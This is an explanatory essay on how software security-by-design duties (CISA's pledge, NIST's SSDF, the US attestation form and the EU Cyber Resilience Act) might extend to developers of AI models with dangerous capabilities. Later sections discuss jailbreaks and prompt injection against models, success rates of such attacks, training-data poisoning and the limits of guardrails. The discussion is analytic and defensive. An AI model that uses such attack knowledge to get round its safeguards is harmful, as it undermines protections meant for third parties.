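# Security-by-design obligations for developers of AI with dangerous capabilities

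## Security by design in software, from principle to law

Security by design is the principle that a maker should build protection into a product from the start of design and take responsibility for the result, so that customers do not have to add protection later. The idea comes from software, where makers for decades sold programs with familiar kinds of flaws and left buyers to install the fixes. Since 2021, governments in the United States and the European Union have tried to get makers to follow the principle through a signed statement from federal suppliers, a public pledge, and a law that sets conditions for sale. It is an open question whether similar rules could bind companies whose AI models might help someone carry out a biological, chemical or other mass-casualty attack. That depends on which misuse a developer has to foresee, what protection it can build in and how well that protection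 holds, how it protects the model from theft, what it can still fix after release, and who checks.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training produces model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has a working copy of the model. Users of a hosted model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor the traffic, change the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and retrain, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could materially help someone cause mass harm, for instance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse, such as removing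 hazardous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, or restricting who gets access.

### Who pays for insecure software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the maker did not intend, such as read another person's files. Removing vulnerabilities before release takes the maker time and money, while most of the loss from leaving them in falls on others. In an invented example, a design change would cost the maker $1 million and spare its customers $10 million in expected losses from break-ins. The customers' savings would exceed the cost of the change by $9 million. But if the licence disclaims liability, and the maker expects a break-in to cost it only $200,000 in lost sales and support calls, the change would cost the maker five times what it saves, so the maker ships the product unchanged.

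Buyers mostly cannot tell which product is safer, so they cannot fix this by paying more for it. Before an attack, a vulnerable program looks the same to them as a secure one. A maker that spends less on security can therefore charge less, or ship sooner, without losing customers over it. Some of the loss also falls on people who never bought the software. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a white paper from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), opens with hospitals that cancelled surgeries after breaches. The patients did not choose the hospitals' software, and its price does not reflect the harm that the delays caused them.

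Changing who bears the loss from a security failure can change behaviour. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, gave a well-known example in a 2001 paper on the economics of information security. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States and on the customer in Britain. American banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered less fraud. Anderson's explanation was that American banks had a reason to spend the money well.

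Security by design applies the same reasoning to software makers. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023, which CISA quoted when it launched its own programme, said that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". The case for moving that burden to makers rests on scale as well as fairness. Many makers publish a hardening guide, which explains how to lock a product down after purchase. Millions of customers must then each find, understand and apply the guide, often without specialist staff, whereas one change by the maker protects them all. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who ran CISA's programme until 2025, still make this case in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), the announcement of their new nonprofit. They argue that responsibility should rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, and that operators cannot keep up by patching faster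 now that AI finds old defects so quickly.

CISA also told makers that building security in would save them money on maintenance in the long run, though it conceded that development costs might rise. This is the weaker part of the case, because if the saving were large and reliable, makers would have found it without a government campaign. Regulators in other industries have not relied on this argument. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, examined seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies behind them all started from the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. They also list the risks of government intervention: overly strict requirements can slow innovation, shut out small firms and weaken a country's industry against foreign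 rivals.

### CISA's three principles and its pledge

CISA first published its white paper in April 2023 with nine partner agencies. The October 2023 revision had seventeen, including the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity authorities of Britain, Germany, Japan and Israel. The paper is advisory and sets out three principles.

The most important principle is that makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. CISA says a maker should judge itself by how often its customers suffer break-ins rather than by how much it spends on security. The white paper describes a typical failure, in which a maker repairs one part of its program that accepts dangerous input but leaves the same mistake in other parts, where attackers soon find it. A maker that owned the outcome would have rebuilt the code so that the mistake could not recur anywhere. Ownership also extends to secure default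 settings, which CISA compares to the seatbelts included in every new car at no extra charge.

The other two principles concern how a company runs itself. Makers should practise "radical transparency and accountability", which includes publishing complete records of the vulnerabilities they find. CISA warns readers not to hold a long list of disclosed flaws against a company, since the list may only show that the company searches thoroughly. Senior executives should lead the effort, because only they can decide to delay a product or leave out an attractive but risky feature. CISA accepts that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities. It also says that the three principles apply to AI systems, although some practices may need to change.

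In May 2024 CISA turned the advice into a pledge for makers of business software. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, a log-in that demands a second proof of identity besides the password
- fewer default passwords, meaning passwords that every copy of a product shares
- a significant reduction in at least one whole class of vulnerability, for example by moving to programming languages that rule out memory errors
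- more customers installing security patches, for example through automatic updates
- a published policy that lets outsiders test the products and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit
- prompt and accurate entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, including the root cause of each flaw
- logs and other evidence that let customers notice an intrusion and work out what happened.

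Signatories promise to make a good-faith effort toward the pledge's goals over one year and to publicly document any measurable progress. CISA encourages companies that make no progress to tell it what they tried. Each company decides how to meet a goal and on which products. The pledge has no legal force, and CISA states that it neither enforces nor verifies adherence. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA originally planned firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back because they saw them as regulation under another name.

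CISA announced 68 signatories when it launched the pledge. Six months later there were 248, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) put the number at 367 by June 2026. There is much less evidence that signatories acted on the pledge. Jack Cable, who helped to lead the effort at CISA, told The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* at the six-month mark that perhaps fifteen companies had published concrete, measurable results, and that the quality of these exceeded his expectations. Fifteen was a reasonable number, since no signatory had yet reached the one-year deadline. By June 2025 the deadline had passed for all 68 original signatories, and CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page listed ten companies. The page probably missed some reports, since Cable had already counted more than ten the previous autumn. It was meant to shame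 companies that lagged behind by leaving them off the list, but it does this poorly because customers cannot rely on the list to be complete.

The reports that did appear describe real changes. Microsoft extended multi-factor authentication, Fortinet made automatic security updates a requirement for customers, and Snowflake, a data-storage company, announced that it would block log-ins that relied on a password alone. It is hard to say how much credit the pledge deserves. Snowflake already had reason enough to act, because thieves had stolen data from many of its customers in 2024 through accounts without a second log-in step. Nobody seems to have compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Cable wanted an outside civil-society group to judge progress, so that CISA would not be assessing a pledge it ran itself. He also said that CISA would keep companies that fell short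 on the list, so that customers could see who had failed to deliver what they promised.

Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and Lord and Zabierek followed in April 2025. In August 2026 CISA published a review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports the review's central finding that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities used by attackers belong to flaw types that have appeared on a standard list of the worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. This is good evidence that the market has not fixed problems that have known solutions. It is weaker evidence about the pledge, since much of the software under attack predates 2024, and replacing old code written in unsafe languages takes years. Help Net Security goes further and says that the voluntary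 pledges have underdelivered, and it faults CISA for not asking why. It suggests that one reason for makers' reluctance is that "owning security outcomes" sounds a lot like accepting legal liability.

### What a maker actually does: the Secure Software Development Framework

Pledges and laws both need a description of good practice to refer to. In the United States, that description comes from NIST, the federal standards institute. Its *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, Special Publication 800-218, February 2022) sets out nineteen practices in four groups. It divides each practice into tasks, and for each task it gives examples of how a company might carry it out and references to older standards.

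"Prepare the Organization" covers what a company needs before anyone writes code. One practice is to define the security requirements for development and keep them known at all times. Chainguard's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Table, NIST SP 800-218*, a copy of NIST's table, explains that requirements come from inside the company (policy, business goals) and outside it (laws, regulations), and that collecting and sharing them once saves each team from repeating the work. A programmer who learns of a legal requirement to encrypt customer data after the database is finished will either rebuild it or add encryption to a design that didn't allow for it.

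"Protect the Software" concerns attacks on the software's maker. The practice is to guard all forms of code against unauthorised access and tampering by giving each employee and automated tool only the access its job requires. In an attack that became public in 2020, intruders working for Russian intelligence got into the systems where SolarWinds, a Texas company, assembled its network-management software, and slipped their own code into an official update. Thousands of customers, including US government departments, installed it, following the standard security advice to install updates from the maker promptly.

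"Produce Well-Secured Software" covers design, coding and testing. One of its practices is threat modelling. Before building a feature, the team writes down who might attack it, what they would be after, what routes they could take and how bad the result would be, then chooses a design that closes the most serious routes. For example, a team adding a file-upload button would ask what happens when somebody uploads a program instead of a picture. This takes little effort at that stage because the team can still change the design.

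"Respond to Vulnerabilities" begins after the product is released. NIST asks makers to fix each reported flaw, analyse its root cause, search the rest of the code for the same mistake, and change the development process so that it does not recur. CISA found that makers who patch one flaw at a time do not do this broader work.

NIST's framework sets out outcomes, with no scores or pass mark. A company may use any method that achieves the practice, in whatever depth suits its risks. The same text can therefore serve a bank, a game studio and, with the generative AI supplement on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, a model developer. This flexibility makes it hard for an outsider to decide whether a company has complied. Two companies can both truthfully say that they model threats, even if one spends a week of expert work on every release and the other holds an hour's meeting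 once a year. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft that NIST opened for comment in December 2025, adds new and improved practices, tasks and examples.

### The US attestation, 2021 to 2026

The SolarWinds intrusion led President Biden to sign Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. The order used the government's buying power to promote security by limiting federal agencies to software whose makers followed secure practices. The White House budget office (OMB) gave the details in September 2022 in memorandum M-22-18. Before using a product, an agency had to get an attestation from its maker, a signed statement that the maker followed practices drawn from NIST's framework. In a second memorandum, M-23-16, OMB clarified that the producer of the finished product used by the agency had to sign, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB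 Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. If that producer could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product.

OMB and CISA released a common form in March 2024. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed a statement that the company developed the software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, kept records of where its components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. A company could instead submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor. Otherwise, the agency accepted the form without any inspection. Companies had a legal reason to be truthful, because a knowingly false statement to the federal government is a crime, and a contractor that lies to get paid can also face a civil fraud suit. Agencies began collecting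 forms for critical software in June 2024 and for other software that September.

The requirement was short-lived. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered officials to write attestation into the federal procurement rules, which would have made it a standard contract term. The Trump administration withdrew that order in June. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in the industry took this as a sign that the requirement itself would be withdrawn. On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded both earlier memoranda through memorandum M-26-05. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB said the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", had kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their needs, and had neglected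 insecure hardware.

Agencies may still use the form. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for sellers because each agency can now ask for something different. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the old attestation had also created uncertainty.

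SAFECode is an association of software companies. Its director, Lipner, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that its members did not find the attestation form especially burdensome. A company with a mature security programme would meet the requirements anyway and would produce the evidence as a by-product. The members' main objection was that the form covered only a subset of NIST's practices. SAFECode speaks for companies that already take security seriously, so their experience is weak evidence of how burdensome the form was for a small supplier. It is fair to call the form's effectiveness unproven, but it has not been shown to be ineffective either. The full mandate ran for about sixteen months, too short a time for changes in how companies write software to affect the number of break-ins measurably.

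### The Cyber Resilience Act, step by step

The European Union went further and made security a condition of selling a product. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) entered into force on 10 December 2024. Like EU law on toys and machinery, it requires the maker to show that a product meets legal requirements before putting it on the market. Britain has a narrower law of the same type, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* compares the CISA pledge with this Act, which also targets default passwords but applies to smart devices and is legally binding.

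The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software, including components sold separately, whose expected use involves a connection to a device or network. These include phone apps, operating systems, doorbell cameras and factory controllers, wherever the maker is based. The Act excludes medical devices, cars and aircraft equipment, which have their own rules, and products made exclusively for defence. It also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations that look after free and open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines. The Act covers remote computing only if the maker is responsible for it and the product would lose a function without it. The server behind a thermostat's phone app is therefore covered, but an online service that isn't part of a product generally isn't.

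The maker of a product in scope must carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment and use it at every stage from planning to maintenance. The assessment covers the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, the conditions of use, and how long people will probably keep it. The maker must record how it meets each essential requirement that applies, and explain in writing why it considers any requirement inapplicable. It must also take due care over components from other suppliers, including open-source ones, so it cannot deny responsibility for a flaw just because someone else wrote the code.

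The essential requirements are in Annex I, which has two parts. Part I requires the product to offer a level of security appropriate to its risks and lists thirteen properties it must have where the risk assessment shows they are relevant. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It must come with secure default settings, accept security updates, keep out unauthorised users, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, collect no more data than it needs, and expose as few points of attack as possible. One of the thirteen properties protects outsiders by requiring the product to minimise the harm it does to the services of other devices and networks. An ordinary customer has little reason to pay for that protection, so the economic argument applies fully to it.

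Part II covers how the maker handles vulnerabilities. The maker must list the product's software components, test the product regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about those it has fixed, follow a policy for receiving reports from outsiders, and distribute security updates securely and, as a rule, free of charge. A separate article sets deadlines for reporting attacks to the authorities. Much of Part II resembles the goals of the CISA pledge, but the European maker cannot choose which ones to work on.

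These duties last for a support period that the maker sets in advance. The period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless the product has a shorter useful life. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends at the time of purchase. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later. These rules address the common problem of products that outlast their updates, such as a cheap camera that works for a decade but gets updates for only eighteen months.

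The maker collects the evidence in a technical file, which contains the design description, the risk assessment, the reasons for the support period, the standards applied and the test reports. It keeps the file for at least ten years and gives it to the authorities on request. Before sale, the product goes through a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on how much damage a flaw in that type of product could do.

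| Product class | Examples | Who assesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | word processors, photo editors, most games | The maker itself |
| Important, class I | browsers, password managers, operating systems, home routers | The maker itself if it fully applies recognised European standards or an equivalent; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | An outside body, or a European certification scheme |
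| Critical | smartcards, smart-meter gateways | A European certification scheme where the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

The outside bodies are companies and laboratories approved by a member state. When the Commission proposed the law, it expected about nine in ten products to fall into the default class, where makers assess their own products. The middle route for class I depends on standards that did not exist when the Act passed. The Commission asked the European standards organisations to write them in 2025, and in November of that year it adopted technical descriptions of the important and critical categories so that makers could tell which class they were in.

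A maker that passes the conformity assessment signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product or, for software, on the declaration or the product's website. Without the mark, the maker may not sell the product in the EU. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules once products are on sale. They can demand the technical file, test the product, and order the maker to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. A maker that breaches the essential requirements or its core duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €10 million or 2% for most other breaches, and €5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information.

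The Act as adopted applies in stages. The rules for approving outside assessors have applied since 11 June 2026, and the reporting duties since 11 September 2026. Everything else, including the essential requirements and the CE mark, applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from the main requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties still cover them. As of the end of 2026, no maker has had to meet Annex I to sell a product, and there is no evidence on whether the Act makes products more secure.

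### From pledge to condition of sale

The three instruments cover broadly similar engineering practices but differ in what a government can withhold from a maker that does not follow them. Under the pledge, CISA can withhold only its good opinion. Under the attestation, an agency could refuse to buy the software, which mattered only to companies with federal contracts. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the authorities can keep a product out of a market of some 450 million people. Mitch and colleagues describe much the same range of options for AI developers: self-regulation, an industry certificate, an authorisation for federal use, and standards that the government enforces. They expect security, compliance and the burden on industry all to rise along that range. These are judgements informed by case studies and interviews, and nobody has measured the effect for AI.

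These measures also range from easy to hard to undo. CISA's programme lost its leaders within a few months of a change of government. OMB ended the attestation mandate in four paragraphs. The European Parliament and the member states would have to pass another law to repeal or rewrite the Cyber Resilience Act. A company deciding whether to spend several years rebuilding its products will put more trust in a rule that is likely to still be in force when it finishes. But this durability is a drawback where the technology changes faster than the legislature can act, because mistaken requirements also stay in force.

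A rule can be binding, however, without anyone outside the company examining the product. No outside body checked compliance with the CISA pledge, and the US attestation relied on an executive's signature. Under the European law, the maker of a default-class product assesses it internally and keeps a technical file that authorities may never open. Self-assessment is reasonable for a word processor, because authorities can act after something goes wrong and the damage can usually be repaired. The European law does not allow makers of firewalls to rely on self-assessment alone.

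## Where the software model fits AI and where it does not

AI developers do much of the same work as other software makers. They write code to train their models, run the models on servers, and have to keep intruders out of both. The software duties apply to this work with little change. They fit less well when someone uses an intact model, often through a valid account, to hurt other people. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives three reasons why this is hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, misuse of a widely used model is hard to prevent, and capabilities spread quickly.

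The table pairs each of seven software duties with the closest measure an AI developer can take against misuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block.

| Duty | In software | Closest AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | A list of attackers, targets and routes, made before design | The same list for attacks on the model, and a similar one for misuse by its users | Yes, though US guidance on misuse is a draft |
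| Safe defaults | Protective settings switched on at sale | Refusals and filters that apply to every user | Partly: people who download weights can remove them |
| Removing a class of flaw | Languages that rule out memory errors | Leaving hazardous material out of training | No, for jailbreaks |
| Component list | An inventory of code from other suppliers | Records of training data, code libraries and earlier models | Partly: the origin of some data is unknown |
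| Testing | Checks against a specification, plus simulated attacks | Tests of dangerous capabilities, plus simulated attacks | Partly: there is no full specification |
| Patching | Updates that customers install | Changes on the developer's own servers | Yes for hosted models, no for released weights |
| Support period | Usually at least five years under EU law | None | No |

The component list is a software duty that AI developers can also follow, but it is much less useful for AI. When researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free code, in December 2021, companies with good inventories could look up which of their products contained it. A model developer can list its code libraries in the same way. For training data, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024), NIST's supplement for AI developers,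 advises tracking where the data came from and recording which data have no known origin. However, it asks developers only to consider disclosing the result. Even a perfect list of training data would reveal little about misuse, because knowing that a model was trained on ten thousand virology papers is not enough to know what it can do with them.

A support period protects customers who still depend on a product after its maker has lost interest in it. When a developer retires a hosted model, nobody is left with an unsupported copy, so a duty to provide support matters little there. Copies of an open-weight model can stay in use for as long as people keep them, and the risk from them may grow as users learn to get more out of the model or to get around its safeguards. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft also known as AI 800-1, suggests that developers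 allow for this before release by leaving a margin of safety between the risk they estimate and the risk the model may actually pose in use.

### A product that works as built

Software vulnerabilities are unintended, and honest customers lose nothing when a maker fixes one, but AI developers often work hard to produce capabilities that are dangerous. A model that can explain why a laboratory procedure failed is useful to a vaccine researcher, and could be useful to someone growing a pathogen for the same reason. Removing that ability would protect the public but also take away something the researcher pays for.

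If the capability is not a defect, a duty to fix defects is best understood as applying to the safeguards. When a developer decides its model should refuse a kind of request and a rephrased version gets through, the safeguard has a flaw in the ordinary sense. NIST takes this view in AI 800-1, which includes weaknesses in safeguards among "model flaws" and recommends the usual software measures for handling them: a policy for receiving reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and cash rewards. On this view, the developer is responsible for the safeguards, and how strong they must be depends on the capability.

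Product law already has cases of this type. A disposable lighter that makes a flame is working properly and poses little danger to the adult who buys it, but small children got hold of lighters and started fatal fires. Since 1994, US rules have required lighters that at least 85% of a test panel of young children cannot operate. The maker has to design against foreseeable misuse by someone other than the buyer, and the regulator accepts a pass mark below 100%. AI is harder on both counts. Attackers can share instructions for defeating a safeguard, which young children don't do with lighters. A pass mark of 85% would also be far too low, because a safeguard that fails for one capable attacker could contribute to thousands of deaths, while a lighter that fails starts one fire.

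### When the attacker is a customer

Most security engineering separates people who have permission to use a system from people who do not. This distinction no longer separates safe users from dangerous ones, so NIST AI 800-1 uses two terms. "Unauthorized access" means a break-in, such as the theft of a model's weights. "Unauthorized use" means that someone with a legitimate account jailbreaks the model or breaks the terms of service. Stronger passwords and better encryption do much to prevent break-ins, but they don't stop account holders from misusing the model.

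Market incentives are also worse for AI than for ordinary software, because competition for customers pushes toward weaker safeguards instead of merely failing to push toward stronger ones. Software customers want to be safe from intruders, even if they cannot tell which product is safer. An AI customer gains nothing personally when the model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, and loses something when the same safeguard blocks a harmless question. A hypothetical service that handles a billion requests a day and wrongly refuses one in ten thousand would turn away 100,000 harmless requests daily, and some of those users would complain or move to a competitor. The people whom the safeguard protects are mostly not customers and will never know that it worked.

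Conventional software can also harm third parties. In 2016 the Mirai network of hijacked cameras and routers, many with factory passwords, knocked major websites offline, and most of the devices' owners noticed nothing. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to minimise harm to other devices and networks addresses such cases. But those owners were innocent, and a patch or a better password served their interests as well as everyone else's, whereas a user who wants an AI model's help with an attack will resist every fix.

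Two software practices, vulnerability disclosure and logging, are harder to transfer to AI than they seem. CISA wants software makers to publish full records of their vulnerabilities, which works because customers can respond by installing the patch. But customers can do nothing about a published jailbreak, and attackers can use it until the developer fixes it. AI 800-1 therefore asks for as much detail as developers can share without making the safeguards ineffective. Logging also serves a different purpose in AI. The CISA pledge promotes logs so that customers can spot intruders, but an AI developer has to look for misuse among its own customers, and NIST adds that it should preserve their privacy while doing so.

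### Testing without a specification

A programmer can test a log-in page against a short rule that it should let in people with the right password and keep out everyone else. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a general-purpose model. For example, "Do not help anyone make a chemical weapon" does not settle how a model should respond to a medical student who asks how nerve agents affect the body, or a novelist who wants a plausible poisoning. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel from 30 countries, found that developers still struggle to specify desired behaviour precisely enough for models to follow it reliably across real-world uses.

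Reading a model's code does not help much either. In conventional software, developers write explicit instructions that a reviewer can follow line by line, whereas a model learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that a security tool can flag a change to the code, but poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Capabilities that nobody planted leave no obvious trace either, so the developer has to look for them by trying tasks on the model, and a failed attempt may only mean that the tester prompted it badly.

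Part of this objection applies to all software. Testing can show that a program has bugs but can almost never show that it has none, and regulators still require tests. AI developers, however, have less ability to narrow the problem. A software team can isolate the part of a program that handles passwords, specify it fully and sometimes prove it correct, but a model has no such separate part for chemistry. Developers instead test samples of the model's behavior, and NIST warns in AI 800-1 that performance on one task may not predict performance on another that looks related. It recommends cheap tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, followed by slower, more realistic ones if the results are inconclusive. A rule could require developers to follow that sequence and keep records of it, but it could not yet require a test result that establishes that a model is safe, as a pressure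 test can for a boiler.

### No equivalent of a memory-safe language

For decades programmers fixed memory errors one at a time. In older languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, and attackers exploit this to run their own code. Memory-safe languages restrict what a programmer can write and check the rest while the program runs, which prevents most errors of this kind. CISA's campaign to remove whole classes of flaw depends on methods like this.

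No known method does the same for jailbreaks. Developers train models on examples of attacks and add filters, which makes attacks succeed less often but does not stop them all. Bengio and colleagues report that, in developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, a related technique that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The same gap appears in the NIST supplement for AI developers, which repeats the general software task of searching for similar vulnerabilities to eradicate a class of them. In the column for AI-specific advice on that task, Booth and colleagues wrote "No additions".

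There is a mathematical argument that the gap is permanent. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can derive every mathematical truth, to prove that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. NIST, where he works, presented the proof in June 2026 as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a more exact result for models that can produce any finite string of text. A guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a given output breaks the policy. Developers therefore cannot promise perfect guardrails for every policy, although they can for some, such as a ban on one particular sentence, which a program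 can check for by comparing it with the output.

These theorems are weaker evidence against an AI duty than they first appear. Ordinary software faces a similar limit. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will behave in a given way. Memory-safe languages get around this by rejecting some programs that would have run harmlessly, and programmers accept that because the loss is small. An AI developer could be equally strict by letting a model answer only questions from an approved list, which might suit a tax helpline but would make a general assistant nearly useless. The practical obstacle is therefore how much usefulness a model loses under strict limits, which the proofs do not measure. They also do not measure how often errors happen, as *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out. They do show that no developer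 could comply with a statute requiring safeguards that no one could ever bypass, or truthfully advertise such safeguards.

### Patches that reach everyone, and patches that reach no one who matters

Patching is the duty that is easier to meet for hosted AI than for most software. A maker of office software has to wait for millions of customers to install an update, whereas a developer that tightens a filter on its own servers changes the service for every user at once. Repairs to the model itself are slower and more expensive because they can require more training, and Booth and colleagues advise developers to plan for the time and expense of rebuilding. They also recommend setting criteria in advance for when to return to an earlier version or stop using a model. A company can roll back or withdraw a hosted model in a day if it is willing to lose the revenue.

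Once weights are public, almost none of this works. AI 800-1 describes the options for rolling back a released model, or preventing further sharing and modification, as "severely limited". Old copies of ordinary software also remain in use for years, as defenders of open release could point out, but the owner of an outdated router usually has something to gain from the update. The people an open-weight developer was worried about will keep the old model, though honest users may well download the improved one. European authorities can order a recall under the Cyber Resilience Act, but this would have little effect on copies in private hands.

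Developers of open-weight models still have a duty to build in security by design, but they must meet nearly all of it before release because they cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. AI 800-1 suggests releasing in stages, with a hosted version first so that the developer can observe how people use the model before anyone downloads it. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, so the question matters for capable models. Outside researchers also use open weights to study how models fail, and a requirement that only hosted models could meet would end much of that work.

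### Hosted models and open weights under product law

Product law assumes that a maker hands something over. The Cyber Resilience Act stretches this to remote computing only where the product's maker designed it or is responsible for it and the product needs it to work. The results for AI are odd. Suppose a developer offers one model in three ways:

- On a website, the developer supplies a service and no product, so the Act generally does not apply.
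- In the developer's own phone app, the app is a product. It cannot answer anything without the model, so the servers that run the model count as part of it.
- In another company's app, which pays to send questions to the model, that company is the maker of the product. It did not design the model or take responsibility for its design, so the developer's servers probably stay outside.

No authority has yet applied the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to an AI model, because the Act's main duties have not begun. Cloud services that fall outside the Act may come under NIS2, a separate EU law on how important organisations keep their services running and intruders out of their networks. Neither law settles much about misuse. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements protect devices, data and networks, and an app could meet them all and still answer a question it should have refused.

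Open weights raise a different problem, because the Act can exempt the original developer and put the duty of due care on a small firm that knows little about how the model was made. The exemption covers non-commercial free and open-source software, whose licence must let anyone see the source code and use, change and pass on the program freely. Many open-weight models fail this test because their licences forbid certain uses, or because the developer keeps the training code and data private. It is also unclear whether weights count as software when they come without a program to run them. A model that does qualify is exempt if its developer gives it away without making money from it. If a start-up then builds the model into a product for sale, the start-up becomes the maker and has to take due care over the component. AI 800-1 instead addresses the original developer, who has the most insight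 into the model's design and can reduce risks early for everyone downstream.

A legislature can still regulate hosted models, but the law has to name the model or the developer, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act names a product. The EU did this in its AI Act, whose ordinary rules use conformity assessment copied from product safety law. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents* that lawmakers added a separate set of rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. They argue that the Act as a whole still assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. That assumption fits a word processor reasonably well, but not a model that customers connect to new tools every month.

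### Inherently safer design

Chemical engineering offers a second model, and in some ways a closer one, because a chemical plant can be dangerous while working exactly as intended. In 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued afterwards that engineers spent too much effort on controlling large stocks of hazardous material and too little on asking whether they needed them. His phrase "what you don't have, can't leak" became the field's motto. The approach, now called inherently safer design, has four main strategies: keeping less of the hazardous substance, replacing it with a safer one, using it under milder conditions, and simplifying the plant so that less can go wrong. Alarms, valves and emergency procedures then deal with whatever hazard remains.

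The Bhopal disaster of 1984 shows why the order matters. A pesticide plant in India leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, and killed thousands of people. The plant's barriers against such a leak included a cooling system, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it, but none was working properly that night. The chemical was only an intermediate in making the pesticide, and the company did not have to store tonnes of it. Some other manufacturers later changed their processes to use it up almost as soon as they made it.

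Most protection of AI models today consists of barriers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the research centre GovAI, describes five current practices: filtering the data before training, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Filtering most clearly removes the hazard, because a jailbreak has less to unlock if the model never learned the dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues found some support for this. Filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It also seems to protect open-weight models more robustly than trying to make a trained model forget, which a small amount of further training can reverse.

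The other strategies have rougher counterparts in AI. Replacing the hazard could mean giving most customers a model without advanced biology, which they do not need for help with email or tax returns, and reserving a specialist model for laboratories the developer has vetted. Milder conditions might mean a staged release or a version with fewer tools. AI 800-1 makes one recommendation that fits Kletz's approach. If a model would be safe only while nobody steals it, the developer should build it only after sufficiently addressing the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

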